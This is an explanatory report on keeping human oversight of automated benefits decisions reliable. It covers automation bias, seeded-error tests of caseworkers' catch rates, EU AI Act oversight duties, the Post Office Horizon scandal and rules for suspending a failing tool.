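Suppose a tool makes 300 wrong recommendations a month, and caseworkers catch 40% of them when they start using it but only 20% two years later. The number they let through rises from 180 to 240 a month, or 720 more uncorrected errors a year, although the tool has not changed.

The effect on the total number of wrong decisions depends on why the catch rate fell. If the caseworkers have only become more reluctant to overrule the tool, their sensitivity is still 1.80, and they also reverse fewer correct recommendations. If they have lost skill and still reverse 2% of correct recommendations, their sensitivity has fallen to about 1.21.

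| Result per month | 40% caught | 20% caught, more reluctant | 20% caught, less skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 180 | 240 | 240 |
| Right recommendations reversed | 194 | 40 | 194 |
| All wrong decisions | 374 | 280 | 434 |
| Harm if accepting an error is four times as bad as a wrongful reversal | 914 | 1,000 | 1,154 |
| Recommendations overruled | 314 | 100 | 254 |

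Reluctance reduces the total number of wrong decisions here, and does more harm than good only if accepting an error is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrongful reversal. Loss of skill makes things worse in either case. A reluctant caseworker may need a reminder of how an error harms the claimant, while one who has lost skill needs practice.

In both cases, caseworkers overrule fewer recommendations. A manager who counted each overruled recommendation as an error by the tool would conclude that the tool had improved, and might cut the time allowed for review.

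If the office also retrained the tool on approved decisions, the tool's errors would become harder to remove. Wrong recommendations that caseworkers accepted would make up 12% of the examples from irregular earners at first and 16% two years later. The office can avoid this by retraining only on claims that caseworkers decided from full records without seeing the tool's answer. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose, for agents, checking approvals against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the system.

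### Practice, rotation and training for new staff

The most direct way to keep a skill is to use it regularly without automated help. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. Neither paper reports a trial of its proposal.

The Polish study suggests that regular work without AI may not be enough to preserve skill. After they began using AI, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, but their detection rate fell anyway. Something other than the AI may have caused the fall, in which case the study does not show whether such practice is needed.

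The benefits office can test the idea without much staff time. If each of its ten caseworkers decides ten irregular earners' claims a month from full records, at 40 minutes each, the practice takes 67 of the office's 1,000 hours. This cuts the time for reviewing each recommendation from 6 minutes to about 5.6. The caseworkers would also get fewer of these 100 claims wrong, about five at their usual error rate of 5%, compared with about 14 if they reviewed the tool's recommendations and caught 40% of the errors.

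Someone should check a sample of the practice decisions and tell the caseworkers what they got wrong, because practice without feedback can reinforce a mistake. The office can also use old claims with known answers for practice, which serve the same purpose as the simulators Bainbridge recommended where hands-on control is impractical. These claims can include errors that a caseworker would otherwise see once a year, but not faults that nobody has discovered yet.

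Rotation moves people between reviewing the tool's output and other work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it to reduce both fatigue and overreliance. The evidence that attention fades within about half an hour supports changing tasks during a shift, but is less relevant to swapping jobs every few months. Whether rotation preserves skill depends on the other job. A week of deciding claims without the tool rests a caseworker's attention and gives her practice in calculating income, while answering the phone only rests her attention. If each caseworker changed jobs once a week and needed half an hour to settle in, rotation would take about 20 hours a month, and everyone would also need training for two jobs.

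New recruits need more than practice sessions, because they have no earlier skill to maintain. The tool also handles steady earners' claims without error, so an efficient office would never give a recruit the easy cases her older colleagues learned from. The less experienced doctors in Norway did not lose skill after using AI, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so the result doesn't show what happens to people who learn with an AI from their first day. These doctors also didn't clearly learn anything from the AI, since their improvement was no longer significant after it was removed.

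A recruit who has never calculated a fortnight's income has little chance of noticing when the tool gets it wrong. One option is to have each recruit decide 100 real claims before seeing any of the tool's recommendations, starting with claimants who have steady earnings and moving on to those with irregular ones. If each claim takes the recruit an hour and a senior caseworker 20 minutes to check, this requires about 133 hours of staff time per recruit, far more than a 20-hour course on AI. No trial has shown that it produces better reviewers.

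These costs become harder to justify as the tool improves. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. The office can limit the costs by letting some skills lapse. While random checks confirm that the tool gets steady earners' claims right, experienced caseworkers can practise only on irregular earners' claims.

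## Measuring oversight and stopping a tool that is wrong

If a benefits office's tool is right on 97% of claims, a caseworker who approves every recommendation without reading it is also right on 97%, but she catches none of the tool's errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the presence of an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight, though operators often cite the person who signs off each decision as proof that they control a tool. The figures that managers can easily pull from their records are also little help in judging whether oversight is reliable. The table compares four reviewers who each handle a month's 10,000 claims.

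| Reviewer | Agrees with the tool | Decisions right | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Overrules 3% of claims at random | 97% | 94.2% | 3% |
| Catches 40% of errors, reverses 2% of right recommendations | 96.9% | 96.3% | 40% |
| Makes no mistakes | 97% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect reviewer has the same agreement rate as one who overrides the same number of claims at random. Overall accuracy can rank a caseworker who accepts every recommendation without reading it above one who catches 40% of the errors but wrongly overrides a larger number of correct recommendations. The office can tell these reviewers apart only if it knows which recommendations were wrong.

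### Planting known errors

The office could learn this by investigating a random sample of claims using full records. But only 3% of recommendations are wrong, so it would have to investigate about 1,667 claims to find 50 errors. At 40 minutes each, that would take about 1,111 hours, which is more than all the caseworkers together have for review in a month.

It's much cheaper to plant errors. A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real cases to measure the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct. Airports have long tested their baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In the benefits office it could work as follows:

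1. Someone outside the review team takes 50 old claims with full records and known answers, and changes the names and dates.
2. She attaches a wrong recommendation to each, of a kind the tool really makes.
3. The software mixes these claims into the caseworkers' ordinary queues over a month.
4. It removes each one after review, before any payment or letter goes out, and records whether the caseworker corrected it.

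Reviewing the 50 claims takes caseworkers five hours. Suppose they correct 20. The estimated catch rate *p* is 20/50, or 40%, and a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96, the confidence interval for the share of errors that caseworkers catch runs from about 28% to 54%, so between about 140 and 220 of the tool's 300 real errors a month get past them. That is precise enough to refute a manager's assumption that they catch 80%, but it's a poor basis for spotting a decline. The last column of the table gives the chance that a second test of the same size would show a statistically significant drop if the true rate had fallen from 40% to 20%.

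| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval | Chance of detecting a fall to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 28% to 54% | about 60% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% | almost 90% |
| 200 | 80 | 33% to 47% | about 99% |

The interval accounts for chance but not for a bad choice of seeds. The labellers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues were far better at catching misspelt figures than errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. An office that planted typing mistakes could therefore report a high catch rate while its caseworkers missed most of the averaged incomes. The best seeds are copies of errors that full checks have already uncovered. The office still needs some random checks, because it can't plant errors of a kind that nobody has discovered.

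A caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch all 50 seeds. The office should therefore also plant old claims with correct recommendations and count how many of these the caseworkers reverse. If they reverse 6 of 300, the rate is 2%, with an interval from about 0.9% to 4.3%. These claims take another 30 hours to review. From both rates, the office can calculate the caseworkers' sensitivity and criterion to find out whether they can't recognise errors or are reluctant to act on their doubts.

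### Keeping the test safe, secret and fair

A seeded error that escapes the test could cut a family's income. The safest seeds are copies that aren't attached to any active claim and carry a hidden marker that blocks payment. Before the test starts, somebody should send a few through the system to confirm that they stop where they should, since AI companies have learned from misconfigured tests that a barrier they planned may not actually be in place. At the end of the month, the number of seeds removed must equal the number planted.

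Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. Copied claims may have odd reference numbers, or arrive together on a Monday, and colleagues will mention it. Suppose caseworkers recognise a quarter of the seeds as tests and correct all of those, but catch only 20% of the rest. The measured catch rate is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40

The office would report 40% when the true rate is 20%. It can check for this problem by comparing how long caseworkers spend on seeded and ordinary claims, and by asking a few of them afterwards to pick the seeds out of a mixed pile. If they do better than chance, the seeds need to look more like ordinary claims.

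Using too many seeds would probably make the caseworkers catch more errors during the test than they normally do, because people look harder for things that turn up more often. Fifty seeds raise the share of wrong recommendations from 3% to about 3.5%, which nobody will notice, but a thousand would raise it to about 12%.

Caseworkers may reasonably object that a secret test is workplace surveillance. The office can tell them that seeds exist, what they are for and who sees the results, without revealing which claims are seeds. It should publish results for the team but keep them out of individual appraisals, partly for fairness and partly because each caseworker sees too few seeds for a precise estimate. If ten caseworkers share fifty seeds equally, each gets five, and one who catches two could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 12% to 77%. A manager who disciplined people on such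 figures would mostly be punishing bad luck. Caseworkers who feared for their jobs would also start to overrule the tool at the slightest doubt. This would raise the catch rate but harm claimants whose recommendations were right.

### Four conditions that an auditor can check

A low catch rate shows that review is failing but not why. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a way to look for the reason. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

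The first condition is causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. Somebody who can only watch lacks it, as does somebody with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that isn't connected to anything. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it, which requires far less than perfect knowledge. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove it, as can a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. The last condition, fitting intentions, means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseeing university admissions, who could meet the other three conditions and use them to disadvantage applicants of colour.

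Intentions can also be wrong without malice. For example, a personnel manager's duty to prevent unfair hiring may conflict with the duty to recruit the strongest candidates. Accountability may make people pay more attention when they expect to explain their decisions, but if they have to file a report only when they overrule the tool, they may let an error stand to avoid the report.

An auditor can turn each condition into a question with an observable answer.

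| Condition | Question | How to answer it in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | When a caseworker changed an amount, did the claimant receive the changed amount? | Follow 20 reversals through to the bank payment |
| Epistemic access | Could a skilled person have recognised the error from the same screen in the same time? | Give an expert the seeded claims, with six minutes for each |
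| Self-control | Do caseworkers catch as many errors in the last hour of a shift as in the first? | Compare the catch rates on seeds by time of day |
| Fitting intentions | Does a caseworker lose anything by correcting the tool? | Compare the paperwork, targets and appraisals for approvals and reversals |

If the expert misses the errors too, the office needs better screens or more time per claim, and training the caseworkers will do little. If the expert catches nearly all of them, the cause is probably attention or incentives. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, suggests that satisfying and motivating work makes good intentions more likely. But it says designers may not be able to stop someone who means harm.

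Sterz and colleagues reached their conditions by argument and didn't test whether offices that meet them catch more errors. They also leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because the overseer of a factory robot needs different amounts from the overseer of an admissions tool. An auditor who has only the four questions can therefore interpret them so that the office passes. Measuring the share of errors the office catches leaves less room for interpretation.

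### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. It divides this duty between the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. The benefits office would be a deployer.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the EU AI Act describes as the possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on the system's output.

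The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though the duties it lists do not mention automation bias. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

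None of these duties applies yet to a benefits tool. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028.

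Some harmful software will fall outside these rules because the Act covers only what it defines as an AI system. Its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people, so Article 14 may not apply to a hand-coded income-averaging rule.

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the clause on automation bias for requiring awareness of the bias rather than a reduction in it, so a provider may decide that a paragraph in the manual is enough. They also object that the clause places the explicit duty on the provider, although the deployer controls workload, staffing and training, which all affect the bias. They argue that a deployer's duty to provide competent overseers should include awareness of automation bias, but a court would have to accept that reading.

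The bias is also hard to prove after the fact. One wrong approval isn't enough, because careful reviewers sometimes approve errors too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions, or to look for approvals made too fast for anyone to have read the file. Seeded errors would be better evidence, since they show how the same reviewers handled dozens of cases with known answers. An office might prefer not to collect this evidence because it could be used against the office in court.

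How regulators will test compliance with human oversight requirements is still unsettled. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes. One is a checklist, with items such as "There is a stop button". The other is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect and correct its errors. Checklists are cheap, but an office can tick every box even if its overseers catch no errors. Experiments test oversight directly, but they need specialist staff, their results may not carry over to another workplace, and they may need repeating after every software update or change of personnel. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear.

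This trade-off is less severe than it looks for the benefits office, because the 50 seeds a month take five hours to review and have known answers.

### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do more harm than having none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) analysed 41 policy documents from around the world. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty tools without fixing them. Agencies and vendors gain a false sense of security, and they can avoid accountability by blaming the human overseer when something goes wrong.

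For example, suppose the benefits office's managers refuse to use any tool that gets more than 5% of a group's claims wrong. The present tool gets 20% of irregular earners' claims wrong, so they would have to reject it. But they approve it because the vendor points out that a caseworker checks every recommendation. If caseworkers catch 40% of the errors and reverse 2% of the correct recommendations, 13.6% of irregular earners' claims still end in a wrong decision.

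Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any planned human review will work. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the tool only with approval.

The best reply begins with cases, cited by Sterz and colleagues, in which operators caught the mistakes of automated systems. One comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and Maria De-Arteaga and co-authors found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, so they probably had the epistemic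 access that a caseworker with a single averaged figure lacks.

A legal duty of oversight also gives people powers that an operator might otherwise withhold. Without it, an office would not have to keep the tool's logs, find out how to switch it off or let anyone overrule it. Abolishing the duty would leave offices with the same faulty tools and fewer ways to correct them.

The disagreement depends largely on whether anybody checks that oversight works. Green's criticism applies fully to a rule that a signature can satisfy, but much less to one that requires measuring, before the tool goes live, what share of its errors overseers catch. Green's own proposal is close to the second kind of rule. Article 14 could become either kind, because it requires effective oversight but leaves standards bodies and courts to decide how to test it.

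### Horizon and the convicted subpostmasters

In the British Post Office scandal, the people who knew that the software was wrong had no power over it. From 1999 the Post Office equipped branches across the United Kingdom with Horizon, an accounting system built by the company that became Fujitsu Services. Subpostmasters, who ran most of these branches as independent businesses, had to make their cash and stock match Horizon's figures. When Horizon showed more money than was in the till, the Post Office held them responsible for the difference.

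Some of these shortfalls did not exist. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000, and when she followed the instructions, it doubled on the screen. The Post Office accused her of stealing £36,000, and she pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid the theft charge. The helpline told many subpostmasters who complained that nobody else was having such problems. Because staff treated every complaint as one person's error or dishonesty, they never took the growing number of complaints as evidence about the software.

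The Post Office could prosecute people itself, and it brought roughly 700 of the cases that ended in convictions, almost one a week for about 15 years. When so many people with clean records suddenly appeared to be stealing, it should have asked what else had changed in their branches.

A change in English law made the software harder to challenge. Until 2000, anyone who used computer records as evidence in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts then presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster therefore had to produce evidence of a fault, but the records of known faults belonged to Fujitsu, and the Post Office often failed to disclose what it had. The Post Office also wrongly denied for years that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely.

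A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that about 1,000 people had been convicted on the basis of Horizon data, and that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal. It also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could produce errors, while the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate. The volume dealt mainly with the harm people suffered and with compensation, and left most of the question of individual blame for later.

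Parliament quashed the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute in May 2024, and Scotland passed its own law soon afterwards. Reform of the evidence rule has been slower. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how courts should treat computer records. The presumption was still in force then, more than five years after a High Court judge found that the original Horizon system was not remotely robust.

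The presumption has a sensible purpose, since courts would stall if prosecutors had to prove from scratch that every breathalyser and phone record was reliable. A narrower rule could keep most of that benefit by requiring anyone who relies on disputed software to disclose its fault log and any similar complaints. This takes little work when the software is reliable, and it would have changed many of the Horizon trials.

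### Why organisations keep a failing system

The Post Office had several chances to stop relying on Horizon. The magazine *Computer Weekly* reported the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In 2013, independent accountants hired by the Post Office reported problems with the system, and one of the Post Office's lawyers advised that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about known faults. The Post Office still fought a group of 555 claimants in the High Court, and in 2019 it tried and failed to have the judge removed before losing the case.

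Psychologists call this pattern escalation of commitment, in which people respond to bad results by putting more into the course of action that produced them. Barry Staw demonstrated it in 1976 by having 240 business students play the manager of a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while others read that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then learned whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and distributed another $20 million. Students who had picked the division themselves and seen it do badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the chosen division about $8 million to $10 million.

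This happens partly because people want to show that their first decision was right, and partly because of the sunk-cost error, which means counting money already spent when deciding whether to spend more. Suppose the benefits office has spent 2 million on its tool, and a repair would cost another 1 million and save 800,000. The office can't recover the 2 million either way, so the repair would lose 200,000. A manager who feels that stopping would "waste" the 2 million will pay for the repair anyway.

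Keeping a system that has failed once isn't always a mistake, because it may still be the best one available, and replacing it has costs that critics tend to forget. Staw's students also had little information and nothing of their own at stake. In the Post Office, the stakes probably made escalation worse, because every conviction made it harder to admit that Horizon was unreliable. Some of the conduct may also have been deliberate, which remedies for bias would not address. The police have been investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice.

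### When the nearest person takes the blame

While an organisation defends its system, it has to blame somebody else for what went wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. According to Elish, quoted in The Straits Times, a human in a complex automated system may become the component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". This happened to the employee in Uber's self-driving car, who bore the liability for its fatal crash. It also happened to the subpostmasters, although they were using Horizon and had never agreed to supervise it.

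Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility help to judge when such blame is fair. On their account, a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A subpostmaster who couldn't see how Horizon had arrived at a balance lacked epistemic access, and one who could only accept the balance or stop trading had barely any causal power.

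A caseworker who spent the afternoon on her phone could also abuse this idea by blaming the system for everything she approved. Seeded errors can help check her claim. If her colleagues catch 40% of errors under the same conditions, the office should expect anyone in her job to miss some, and replacing her will not change the catch rate. If they catch 95%, the office has a reason to ask what she was doing, though it would need many more than five seeded errors to draw a conclusion about one person.

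Blaming the nearest person also makes the next failure more likely. The operator closes the case without examining the tool, and the remaining reviewers learn to hide their doubts.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A procedure for stopping a tool is useless if everyone allowed to use it has a reason not to. The benefits office can decide four things before the tool goes live, when nobody has a failure to defend yet.

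Suppose the office will tolerate wrong decisions on up to 5% of irregular earners' claims. Each month, after the caseworkers have finished, somebody works out 100 of these claims from full records, which takes 67 hours. If ten or more of the 100 decisions were wrong, the office suspends the tool for irregular earners. With a true error rate of 5%, the office would suspend the tool in about 3% of months. At the present rate of 13.6%, it would do so in almost 90%, and the chance of two months in a row without a suspension would be little more than 1%.

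A count can't cover every problem, so written legal advice that the tool's rule is unlawful should also trigger a suspension. The early warnings about Robodebt would have met this test. A cluster of similar complaints should trigger a suspension too, so the helpline needs to log complaints by type.

Someone with the authority to suspend the tool and no stake in its success should decide whether it has failed, rather than the manager who bought it. In Staw's experiment, students put less money into a failing division when someone else had chosen it, which modestly supports giving the decision to another person. The head of appeals might be suitable if she can suspend the tool without first asking the budget holder. Once the trigger is met, the tool should stay off until someone produces evidence that the fault is gone. Otherwise, its defenders can keep it running for years by repeatedly asking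 for another study.

**A fallback that works.** If the tool keeps deciding steady earners' claims without review, caseworkers can decide all 1,500 irregular earners' claims in 1,000 hours, exactly the time the office has. But if the whole tool had to stop, 10,000 claims at 40 minutes each would take 6,667 hours, and most claimants would wait months for their money. Managers who know this will find reasons not to stop it. The office therefore needs an emergency rule, such as paying everyone last month's amount and promising not to recover honest overpayments. It should also rehearse the switch once a year, because forms go missing and people forget how to work without the software.

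**Notice to those affected.** Article 26 will require deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. It doesn't specify what to tell a claimant whose past decision may be wrong. The office should write to everyone in the affected group, explain the fault in plain words and pause any debt recovery. It should also reopen the decisions itself, because many people who received a wrong decision believed it was right. If the tool had run for a year, the office would have to decide 18,000 irregular earners' claims again. At 40 minutes each, this would take 12,000 hours, as much as its caseworkers spend on review in a year. The office should start with the people whose payments the tool cut.
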